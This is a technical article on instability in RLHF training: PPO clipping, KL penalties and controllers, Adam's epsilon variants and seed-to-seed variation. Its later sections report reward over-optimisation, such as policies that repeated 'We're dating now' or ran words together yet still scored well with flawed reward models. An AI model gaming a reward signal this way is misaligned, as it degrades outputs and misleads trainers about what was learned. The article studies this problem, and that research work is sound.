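When a token's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.96 or from 0.010 to 0.012, the ratio is 1.2, exactly at the edge of the clipping range. The first update has a KL of 0.176 nats and the second 0.00018, about a thousand times less. They differ because the combined probability of the other tokens falls from 0.20 to 0.04 in the first case, making each on average five times less likely, but barely changes in the second. PPO computes a ratio only for the sampled token, so the ratio doesn't reflect this drop unless one of the other tokens is sampled.

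If the larger move occurred at all 24 positions of a response, the update KL would be 4.2 nats, or 70% of the 6 nats that OpenAI's code set as the target for a whole run. Real updates are far smaller, but the example shows how loose the limit is.

Ratios can also mislead in the opposite direction. The last two rows of this table are examples from *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026).

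| Probability, old → new | Ratio | Inside 0.8–1.2? | Absolute change | Update KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 → 0.96 | 1.20 | At the edge | 0.16 | 0.176 |
| 0.010 → 0.012 | 1.20 | At the edge | 0.002 | 0.00018 |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | 0.81 | Yes | 0.19 | 0.181 |
| 0.00001 → 0.001 | 100 | No | 0.00099 | 0.00094 |

Clipping would block the last change but allow the one above it, which moves the policy almost 200 times as far. Ratio clipping is therefore too tight for rare tokens, which a policy often needs for exploration, and too loose for common ones.

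### Limiting the divergence itself

PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), directly limits the KL divergence of each update. PPO replaced that limit with clipping because clipping takes much less computation. A full KL limit is awkward for language models because it needs a sum over the whole vocabulary at every token. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ratio clipping as a method that does not enforce a trust region, and cites work from 2019 and 2020 showing that it can fail to control updates.

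Researchers in 2026 looked for substitutes that take less compute. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps PPO's structure but replaces the test on the ratio. DPPO drops a token's gradient when the divergence between the sampling distribution and the current policy exceeds a threshold and the gradient would push the token's ratio further from 1. It always keeps updates that move the ratio back towards 1.

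The divergence can be the KL or the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The simplest version limits the absolute change in the sampled token's probability and treats all other tokens as one, as in the table above. With a threshold of 0.1, DPPO would stop further movement in the first and third rows and permit it in the other two. The KL ranks the rows in roughly the same order.

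DPPO chooses better which tokens to mask, but it still acts only after the policy has crossed the threshold. The first step on a batch can be as large as before, and updates from other tokens can still move a masked token further from the old policy. Simple policy optimisation (SPO), an earlier alternative from 2024, instead gives tokens outside the permitted region a gradient back towards it. It does this by replacing the flat part of PPO's loss with a quadratic penalty that is balanced at the region's edge. But SPO still measures the region in ratios, so like PPO it can miss large changes in the probability of common tokens.

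Wu and colleagues limit the $k_3$ estimate of the update KL at each token, $q_t - 1 - \log q_t$, where $q_t$ is the probability ratio. They show that this is equivalent to clipping the ratio to an asymmetric range, such as 0.80 to 1.23 instead of 0.80 to 1.20. They report more stable training and better final results with GRPO on mathematics problems. As a limit on the true KL, however, it has the same weakness as clipping. The estimate depends only on the ratio, so it is 0.018 whether a token's probability rises from 0.80 to 0.96 or from 0.010 to 0.012. The estimate is accurate when averaged over many samples, but a per-token limit uses only one.

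*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) finds a remaining flaw in methods such as DPPO. They measure the policy's distance from the old policy over the distribution, but use the sampled token's ratio to judge whether an update would increase that distance. The ratio can move further from 1 while the distance shrinks. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and now have 0.51, 0.05 and 0.44. The first token was sampled and has a positive advantage. Its ratio is slightly above 1, so a mask would block any further increase. But a gradient step on that token takes probability mainly from the third, which had grown too much. A small step on the logits reduces the KL from 0.370 to 0.362 nats, so the mask would block an update that brings the policy closer to where it was.

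Large training runs have adopted similar limits. According to Lambert, GLM-5 uses a method called IcePop and Kimi uses an interval for the log-ratio, and both drop the gradients of tokens outside the limit. This is largely because agents that use tools may take dozens of turns, parts of which an older policy has generated, so drift from the sampling policy becomes the main danger. In TMax, a recipe for training agents to work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-workers saw more instability beyond ten turns and none below five.

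Most of these tasks have checkable rewards. Clipping is computed the same way in PPO with a learned reward model, but a divergence limit restricts each update separately, so it would not stop the policy from drifting over many small updates as it is trained against the reward model.

### The adaptive KL controller

The KL penalty is the brake on total drift, and the early RLHF programs adjusted its strength automatically. Ziegler and colleagues had noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ and different seeds sometimes ended at quite different reference KLs, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and updated $\beta$ after every batch:

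$$e_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t).$$

The error $e_t$ is the KL's relative distance from its target, capped at 20% in either direction, and the gain $K$ was 0.1. The coefficient $\beta$ rises when the KL is above the target and falls when it is below.

In OpenAI's code, the gain is the batch size divided by a "horizon" of 10,000 responses. For the style tasks, which had a target of 6 nats, Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024, which gives a gain of 0.102 and agrees with the published 0.1. This limits each correction to about 2% a batch, so $\beta$ needs at least about 34 batches, or roughly 137 gradient steps, to double. With the batches of 512 they used for summarisation, the same horizon would limit corrections to about 1% and doubling would take at least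 68 batches, which is still about 35,000 responses.

A spike that develops over a few updates grows much faster than the controller can adjust $\beta$. Suppose the KL jumps to 18 nats, three times the target, and stays there for ten batches. The controller raises $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.18, and the penalty on a typical response grows from 2.7 to 3.3 points. Most of that penalty comes from the high KL itself, since a fixed $\beta$ would still have given 2.7 points. The cap makes this worse, because every KL above 7.2 nats produces the same correction, whether it is 8 or 80.

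The controller can even weaken the KL penalty before a spike. Training starts at a KL of zero, and $\beta$ shrinks by 2% a batch while the KL is below 4.8 nats. If the KL takes 34 batches to reach that level, $\beta$ will be half its initial value when the run overshoots the target. After a spike, $\beta$ keeps growing until the KL returns to the target, so it may then be too large and push the KL below the target. Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a proportional controller, but $\beta$ accumulates the errors of all earlier batches, which engineers would call integral control. This kind of controller corrects lasting deviations well but reacts slowly to sudden ones.

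Some designs adjust the penalty faster. Lambert notes that the original PPO paper included a variant that doubled or halved the penalty coefficient to keep the KL near a target. That variant penalised the update KL instead of the reference KL. Later work on reinforcement learning with constraints used full PID controllers, which also respond to the present error and how fast it is changing.

RLHF practice has largely moved away from adaptive KL controllers. Hugging Face removed the one in its training library during a rewrite, and Lambert says that recipes that keep the KL penalty have returned to a small fixed $\beta$. This sacrifices little protection against spikes, because the controller was designed to make runs comparable and adjusted $\beta$ too slowly to stop a sudden jump in KL.

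### Penalties that grow faster than the KL

The penalty's effect in this chain was weak in Hugging Face's numbers, partly because of the penalty's form. It usually uses the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model, also called the reverse KL. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared this with the forward KL, which runs from the reference model to the policy, and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average.

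With $u$ again standing for the reference model's probability of a token divided by the policy's, the three penalties before multiplication by $\beta$ are

$$-\log u, \qquad u\log u, \qquad u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{u+1}{2}$$

for the reverse KL, the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

| $u$ | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.43 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
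| 10 | −2.3 | 4.3 | 23 |
| 100 | −4.6 | 64 | 461 |

The reverse KL penalty changes with the logarithm of $u$, so a tenfold change in probability always adds or subtracts 2.3. The Jensen–Shannon penalty grows roughly in proportion to $u$ once $u$ is large, and the forward KL penalty grows faster still. When Wang and colleagues plotted the penalties during PPO training on film reviews, the forward KL grew fastest and the reverse KL slowest.

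This matters for the critic because it has to predict the penalties along with the score. With $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values in their experiments, a token with $u = 100$ receives a bonus of 0.46 points under the reverse KL but a penalty of 46 points under the forward KL. Because the critic minimises squared errors, an error of 46 points counts as much as about 2,100 errors of one point. In a batch of 512 responses, that one response would outweigh the other 511 by about four to one if each of them had an error of one point. The critic can also hardly learn to predict such a penalty, since the policy draws the token only a hundredth as often as the reference model would.

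The penalty also distorts the advantages. Part of the 46 points reaches every earlier token in the response, and whitening then divides the whole batch by a standard deviation that this response has inflated. This leaves most other tokens with advantages near zero. As with $k_3$ in the reward, each penalty pushes the rare token's probability down further, which makes the next penalty larger. With such a divergence, the penalty link could plausibly sustain a spike by itself.

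Wang and colleagues found that PPO was unstable with these penalties in the reward. When they moved the penalty into the loss, where the critic does not have to predict it, PPO reached higher rewards at the same divergence for both the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They trained GPT-2 large with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the difference. They attribute the difference to the critic. Their comparison supports this explanation but does not isolate the critic's effect, because moving a penalty into the loss also changes its gradient, as the previous section described.

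### When the KL falls back

Most PPO runs don't explode, so the loop can't amplify every disturbance. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B on three sets of questions and dialogues for 150 to 200 steps, with a fixed $\beta$ of 0.04 and batches of 64 responses. The reward rose, and the KL usually fell in the second half of training.

They explain this through the objective. While the score is still rising quickly, the gain from drifting away from the reference model outweighs the KL penalty. Once the score levels off, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the penalty, so it moves back towards the reference model with little loss in score. The penalty then works as negative feedback, since a higher KL strengthens the incentive to return.

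Lambert shows a run without a KL penalty ($\beta = 0$), in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned from checkable rewards. Over about a million responses, the KL rose and then fluctuated, with no penalty to bring it down. He considers this curve healthy. The two runs differ in model, algorithm and reward, so comparing them illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Several features of the Llama runs probably helped keep them stable. Singhal and colleagues trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The runs were also short, at most 12,800 responses compared with two million for Ziegler and colleagues. The reward models gave long answers higher scores, but the training program capped answer length (at 156 tokens in two of the three tasks), so the score may have reached a ceiling early. Singhal and colleagues say the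 right KL coefficient and batch size mattered most for stable convergence. A larger batch reduces the noise in each update, and a suitable $\beta$ pulls the policy back strongly enough without preventing it from learning. When they tripled $\beta$ to 0.12, the reward gains were smaller, and even larger values hampered convergence.

A policy whose KL is falling has not necessarily learned what its trainers wanted. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and this added length accounted for 98% of the gain in reward.

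## How can the optimiser's settings alone cause a spike?

Adam, the optimiser in most RLHF programs, has two common versions that take different steps with the same settings. In 2023, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra reproduced OpenAI's first RLHF code at Hugging Face and found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had much larger spikes in KL and score with one version than with the other.

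### How Adam sets the size of a step

Plain gradient descent multiplies each parameter's gradient by a fixed learning rate, so a parameter with a tiny gradient hardly moves. Adam divides by the recent size of each parameter's own gradients, which makes the steps of different parameters more alike. It keeps two running averages,

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

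where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. With the usual values $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ covers roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ the last thousand. (Neither constant has anything to do with the KL coefficient $\beta$.) Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them to $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$. It then changes the parameter $\theta$ by

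$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. PPO's clipping range is also written $\varepsilon$ but is a separate setting.

At the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ equals its absolute value, so their ratio is 1 or −1. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, every parameter therefore moves by the full learning rate in a direction set by a single batch. Steps usually shrink later because gradients with opposite signs cancel in $m$ but not in $v$.

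Suppose a parameter's gradient is pure noise from batch to batch but nearly the same across the four PPO steps on each batch. Adam then moves the parameter by about four times the learning rate on the first batch, but typically by about 1.7 times the learning rate on a later one. OpenAI's code also starts the learning rate at its highest value and lowers it to zero during the run, so Adam's largest steps come when the learning rate is highest.

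### One setting, two formulas

The formula above is the main algorithm of the original Adam paper, and PyTorch follows it. TensorFlow, which OpenAI used in 2019, follows a rearranged version from the same paper:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\hat\varepsilon}.$$

It looks like the same calculation with the corrections moved to the front, but they no longer apply to the small constant. The difference becomes visible when PyTorch's formula is also written with the uncorrected $v_t$:

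$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}.$$

PyTorch's effective constant is therefore $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, which starts small and grows, while TensorFlow's stays fixed. The setting is named `eps` in both, so copying its value from one to the other changes the algorithm. The table shows the effective constants for `eps` = 10⁻⁵ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. The last column gives the largest factor by which a PyTorch step can exceed a TensorFlow step with the same $m$ and $v$.

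| Gradient step | PyTorch | TensorFlow | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 32 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 16 |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 |

How much of this factor a parameter experiences depends on its gradient. At the first step, PyTorch moves it by $\alpha g/(|g|+10^{-5})$ and TensorFlow by $\alpha g/(|g|+3.2\times10^{-4})$. In units of the learning rate, this gives:

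| Gradient | PyTorch step | TensorFlow step | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.91 | 0.24 | 3.8 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 | 0.031 | 16 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.091 | 0.0032 | 29 |

TensorFlow's version thus contains a hidden warm-up. Many training programs raise the learning rate gradually from near zero so that early gradients can't move the model far. With TensorFlow's formula, a parameter whose gradients are far below 10⁻⁵ starts with updates 3% as large as PyTorch's, rising to 80% after 1,000 steps, or 250 PPO batches. A parameter with large gradients gets almost no warm-up. An ordinary warm-up would shrink the updates to all parameters by the same factor, but Huang, Liu and von Werra did not report testing one.

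### The same batch with three optimisers

The recorded batch mentioned in the previous section separates the optimiser from everything else, because its prompts, responses and rewards all come from OpenAI's original program. The Hugging Face engineers trained on it with PyTorch's Adam, the more aggressive version, and with a custom one that uses TensorFlow's formula inside PyTorch. These are the measurements after two passes:

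| | OpenAI's code (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | Custom Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update KL | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Clip fraction | 0.0046 | 0.0202 | 0.0052 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation of log-probability changes | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.027 |

The custom version almost restores OpenAI's values, which rules out most other differences between the two frameworks as the cause of the gap. Sampling noise cannot be the cause either, because all three optimisers used the same responses and rewards. This is the strongest evidence in the post, although it covers only one batch.

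PyTorch's Adam changed the log-probabilities about 2.5 times as much as the original did. The update KL grows roughly with the square of the change, which explains its sixfold increase. The effect on this batch was therefore about the same as multiplying the learning rate by 2.5.

The factor of 2.5 is far below the factor of 29 for a gradient of 10⁻⁶. If every parameter had the same gradient, it would correspond to a gradient slightly below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Real gradients vary widely, but the parameters with the smallest gradients, whose steps grew most, probably contributed little to the change in the policy.

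### The KL of 17.5

The engineers also compared the two versions of Adam in full training runs. Performance was roughly similar with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), PyTorch's Adam produced much larger spikes in reference KL and score, and a higher clip fraction and update KL. The difference was greatest in the sentiment task, where the reference KL reached 17.5 nats in one seed.

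That is almost three times the target of 6 nats, and it means that each sampled token is, on average, about twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model. At the initial $\beta$ of 0.15, the penalty would be 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 at the target, so the policy would need a score 2.6 standard deviations above the starting average to offset it. The actual penalty may have been different, because the adaptive controller changes $\beta$ during training.

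The value of 17.5 is a maximum over several runs, so it is a poor estimate of the typical effect. The project's code page, *lm human preference details*, lists ten random seeds per task for the smallest GPT-2. The post's text doesn't specify the number of seeds for GPT-2 XL or whether the KL later returned to its earlier level. The comparison supports the claim that the optimiser made spikes larger in this model, but estimating how often they occur would require knowing the number of runs.

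Huang, Liu and von Werra offer no tested explanation for why the larger model was affected more, but two are plausible. Adam changes individual weights by similar amounts in small and large models, and a wider layer adds up more of these changes, so the same learning rate can alter its output more. Larger models may also have smaller gradients per parameter, which would put more of their parameters in the range where the two formulas disagree. Measuring both models' gradients at the first step would test the second explanation.

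Nobody seems to have independently replicated the GPT-2 XL comparison. Huang and colleagues ran four seeds per model size in their 2024 study, but all at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the results don't show whether smaller steps would have prevented the outlying runs. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, says optimiser choice has been studied less systematically for post-training than for pretraining, and lists its effect on reward hacking and over-optimisation as an open question.

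### Was it over-optimisation?

Huang, Liu and von Werra wrote that the KL of 17.5 suggested "an undesirable over-optimization". Their experiment shows that which implementation of Adam is used affects the curves. To establish over-optimisation, they would also have needed an independent judgement of the text, for example from people comparing continuations written before the spike and at its peak, but they reported no such comparison.

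A rise in both KL and score is consistent with over-optimisation, because the policy may have found text that the reward model overrates. But in a sentiment task, both also rise when the policy quickly learns to write very positive text. The reward model may have been less reliable for GPT-2 XL, since the human labels came from work with the smaller GPT-2 large.

The team published some clearly bad text from a summarisation run. One response repeated "We're dating now" over and over, at an estimated reference KL of 19.5 nats, and still received a score of 2.09. The KL penalty reduced its reward to 1.50, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.03. With the sentiment task's $\beta$ of 0.15, the penalty would have been 2.9 points and the reward about −0.8.

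In this example, a reward model gives a high score to nonsense at a KL similar to that of the sentiment spike. It doesn't establish what happened in the sentiment run, because summarisation is a different task with longer responses. The summarisation run also appears to have used OpenAI's original code, since the engineers describe running it on the one type of cloud machine that could run that code. If so, the policy was trained with TensorFlow's gentler Adam and still produced this text, so avoiding PyTorch's version would not have prevented it.

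### The learning rate and the length of Adam's memory

Adam divides out the size of the gradient, so the learning rate sets the step size almost directly. For small steps, doubling the learning rate roughly quadruples the update KL. Few studies have directly tested how the learning rate affects KL spikes in RLHF, but experiments in other settings show that training can fail abruptly.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports pretraining runs of a 130-million-parameter model with Adam-Mini, a variant of Adam that shares $v$ among groups of parameters. Learning rates of 0.004 and 0.008 gave final losses of 3.56 and 3.54, but at 0.016 training failed, with a loss of 7.80. Changing $\varepsilon$ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ or $\beta_2$ from 0.9 to 0.98 altered the loss by at most about 0.01. Raising $\beta_1$ from 0.9 to 0.98, however, was as harmful as doubling the learning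 rate to 0.016.

*Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar limit with Atari games and TensorFlow's form of Adam. Increasing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.002 caused large instabilities in both score and loss. In both experiments, doubling a usable learning rate made it harmful, so the hidden factor of 2.5 in the Hugging Face test could plausibly take a run past its limit. Neither experiment trained a language model with PPO, so that limit remains unknown for RLHF.

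$\beta_2$ matters most when gradients suddenly grow, because $v$ takes time to adjust. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long fluctuated around zero and then becomes 100 times larger, always with the same sign. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first larger gradient produces a step of 3.0 times the learning rate, and the steps grow to about 6.5 times before $v$ adjusts. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the first step is 0.45 times the learning rate, and later steps peak at about 1.1 times.

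This means Adam can enlarge an update long after the two versions have become nearly identical. An oversized PPO update might trigger this, since the policy then writes unfamiliar text and the next gradients may be much larger. To check, engineers would have to record gradient sizes along with the KL during a spike, which the Hugging Face measurements do not include.

### Why a larger epsilon is not always safer

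In the Hugging Face experiment, the larger effective constant kept the first updates small. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) notes that reinforcement learning commonly uses a larger $\varepsilon$ than supervised learning. In its simple example, raising $\varepsilon$ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² can stabilise training by avoiding division by very small numbers.

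The benefit depends on how $\varepsilon$ compares with the gradients. If it is much smaller than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, changing it has almost no effect. If it is much larger, the update becomes approximately

$$-\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\hat m_t,$$

which is ordinary gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of $\alpha/\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ then doubles the step. This explains why $\varepsilon$ mattered so much at Hugging Face and so little in the pretraining runs, whose values of 10⁻¹⁰ or less were probably far below most gradients.

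*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a one-variable problem, with an objective that encourages exploration and damps its own gradients. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam largely scales the damped gradients back up to full size, so the policy converges faster but loses its randomness sooner. A larger $\varepsilon$ preserves more of the damping but shrinks the steps, so the paper suggests tuning $\varepsilon$ and the learning rate together.

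Experience with large runs has led some engineers to lower $\varepsilon$ instead. In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) examined four language models pretrained with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The models with 7 and 30 billion parameters trained without sudden failures, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the 546-billion-parameter model had many loss spikes.

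In the largest model, four layers received gradients with an overall size far below $\varepsilon$. Molybog and colleagues propose that such layers almost stop moving, so they receive nearly the same gradient at every step. The rest of the model keeps changing until a batch produces a much larger gradient in these layers. Suppose a parameter's gradient was 10⁻¹⁰, then rises to 10⁻⁷ and stays there. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, its step grows from 1% of the learning rate to 91%. If thousands of parameters do this together, in directions poorly suited to reducing the current loss, the next gradients are larger still and the loss spikes. In the recorded spikes, gradients in the early layers jumped one step before the loss did.

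An observation by Google's PaLM team supports the role of Adam's stored averages, although PaLM used a modified version of Adafactor, a related optimiser. When the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, the spike did not recur. Training on the skipped batches later did not cause a spike either. The data alone was therefore not the cause, and the spike seems to have required a particular batch combined with a particular state of the model and optimiser.

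Molybog and colleagues suggest a lower learning rate, which lengthens training, or a lower $\varepsilon$, which can cause numerical problems in low-precision arithmetic. They also tried lowering $\varepsilon$ or resetting the optimiser's averages when the distribution of $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ changed shape. In initial high-precision experiments, this kept the distribution from taking the shape they associate with divergence. They did not train a comparable model with a different optimiser, which they say would be needed to confirm that Adam is the cause.

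*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, describes a related problem in reinforcement learning. The model's gradients ranged from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, and most were below 10⁻¹⁴. The report says training can fail to converge with the default settings of VeRL, a reinforcement learning library, which are $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$. With those settings, a parameter with a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ moves by a millionth of the learning rate at each step, while one with a gradient of 10⁻⁵ moves by almost the full learning rate. The MiniMax team lowered $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-15}$, which raises the smaller step to 91% of the learning rate, and lowered $\beta_2$ to 0.95, which makes Adam average squared gradients over fewer steps. The team changed both settings together, so their separate effects are unclear. It also trained without a KL penalty and used CISPO,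 an algorithm that clips the weight on each token's gradient instead of removing the gradient as PPO does.

The Hugging Face and MiniMax teams had understandable reasons for moving $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions. Hugging Face wanted to restrain early steps, while MiniMax wanted most of the model's parameters to update at all. Copying a value from another project is risky because gradient sizes depend on the model, the loss and even whether the program averages or sums over tokens.

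### Does reinforcement learning need Adam?

The chain reaction that Molybog and colleagues describe requires gradients to stay similar from step to step. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, found little such similarity in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They measured the cosine similarity between the current gradient and Adam's average of past gradients, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. The MiniMax team also saw only weak correlation between successive gradients.

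The pretraining theory therefore fits most reinforcement learning poorly. PPO is a partial exception, because its repeated passes over a batch should produce similar gradients for a few steps. But even the 7-billion-parameter model of Molybog and colleagues had no spikes, so their theory probably doesn't explain the spikes in GPT-2 XL.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that $\sqrt v$ varied 22 times less across parameters in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning. When $\sqrt v$ is similar across parameters, dividing by it mostly just rescales the learning rate. They then replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), at a much higher learning rate, and trained three models on mathematics with GRPO. SGD's average score was 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than Adam's in five of six comparisons and 1.4 points lower in the sixth. They report that the result also holds for PPO.

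This suggests that Adam's normalisation, which caused the large first steps at Hugging Face, may be unnecessary in some reinforcement learning. But the comparison measures accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show whether SGD would reduce KL spikes under a learned reward model. SGD also has the disadvantage that its step grows a hundredfold when the gradient does, whereas Adam's steps in the earlier example stay below seven times the learning rate.

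## Why do runs that differ only in the random seed end so differently?

Optimiser settings apply to every run in a comparison, so they can make the whole group less stable but cannot explain why one run goes wrong and the others do not. Those runs differ only in the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. Ziegler and colleagues saw runs with the same $\beta$ end at different KLs, and the KL of 17.5 nats in GPT-2 XL came from one seed among several. The best-documented outlying runs are two summarisation models trained by Huang and colleagues, but in that experiment the seed affected much more than the PPO stage.

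### What a seed changes

During PPO, the seed determines the order of the prompts, which token the policy samples at each position, and sometimes which prompts are in the training set. *WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to locate elements on a computer screen, uses the seed to pick 8,000 training prompts, shuffle them and sample the responses. All its runs start from the same checkpoint.

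Newly added parts of a network also start from random weights. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), reward models trained on the same data differ in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. This randomness can also affect the critic, which Huang and colleagues initialize as a copy of the reward model.

Fixing the seed does not make training exactly repeatable, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to question answering, repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by 0.0010 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three runs with the training questions in different orders, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.0054. The first figure comes from a single repeat, so the comparison is rough.

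PPO can amplify small differences because the policy trains on its own responses. Two runs sample different tokens in the first batch, learn from different text, and then sample the second batch from different policies. Chance matters most for rare responses. Suppose the reward model overrates a kind of text that the starting policy produces in one of every million responses, on average. If that rate stayed constant, a run of one million responses would have a 37% chance of never sampling it. In a run that samples it early, the high reward may make it more probable, so that it is sampled again. Runs would then fall into two groups instead of spreading evenly around an average.

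*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this kind of split in 8-billion-parameter agents trained with GRPO. Runs either got stuck in the same failed state or reached the study's best result with that reward signal. The paper has only six observations of this kind and calls the two-state explanation a hypothesis.

### Twelve runs of one recipe

Huang and colleagues trained their models to summarise Reddit posts, with four seeds for each of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). They used the same untuned learning rate at every stage. For each seed they fine-tuned a model on 116,722 human-written summaries, trained a reward model on 92,858 comparisons, and ran PPO for one million responses, or about 8.6 passes through the prompts. GPT-3.5 then compared the final model's summaries of held-out posts with human ones.

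Results generally improved with model size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries nearly 80% of the time. The outliers were the two over-optimised 1-billion-parameter runs from the first section, which had reference KLs of about 50 and 85 nats and win rates below 20%. Their policies ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

Text that leaves out the spaces between words has a high KL because Pythia's tokens usually include the space before a word. Leaving out the space therefore requires different tokens, which the reference model rarely produces in the middle of a sentence. Even if the responses filled the 53-token limit, a KL of 50 nats would mean that each token was on average 2.6 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and 85 nats would mean 5.0 times.

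These two runs had the highest reward after the KL penalty, which is what PPO maximises, of the four runs of that size, even though their penalties were 2.5 and 4.25 points. If one of the other two runs had a KL of 10 nats, its penalty was 0.5 points, so these two must have scored more than 2.0 and 3.75 points higher than it before the penalty. Those gaps are 1.2 and 2.3 times the standard deviation of the 1-billion-parameter reward models' scores on validation data. The other two runs may not have found this kind of text within a million responses, in which case longer training could have ruined them too.

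The KL values of 50 and 85 show that some runs were outliers, but they don't show how fast the KL rose, so these may not have been spikes.

Huang and colleagues report no over-optimised runs among the eight larger models. If two of the twelve runs were bound to over-optimise regardless of model size, there would be a 1 in 11 chance that both were among the four smallest models. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that small models are more vulnerable.

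### PPO or the reward model?

Each of the twelve runs repeated the whole pipeline, not just PPO. Each seed had its own fine-tuned model, which served as the reference model, and its own reward model, which initialized the critic. An outlying run could therefore be due to chance during PPO or to an unusual flaw in its reward model.

The table compares the reward models. The ± values are standard deviations across the four seeds.

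| | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human choices | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |
| Average agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |
| PPO runs reported as over-optimised | 2 of 4 | None | None |

The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 40% of the time on average, which is less than chance. A policy trained on their scores would probably do badly with GPT-3.5 as the judge even without over-optimisation, so the win rates below 20% may partly reflect a disagreement that existed before PPO began. This can hardly be the whole explanation, since summaries without spaces are poor by any standard. The reward models may also have differed from each other, because a 40% average could come from two at 20% and two at 60%. If the two worst reward models were used in the two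 outlying runs, they could explain the failures without any chance differences in PPO.

Differences in score scale are a less likely cause. Doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving $\beta$, so a policy trained with a reward model whose scores are more spread out would drift further. But the spread varied by only about 5% between seeds at the smallest size, compared with 15% at 2.8 billion parameters, where no run was reported as over-optimised.

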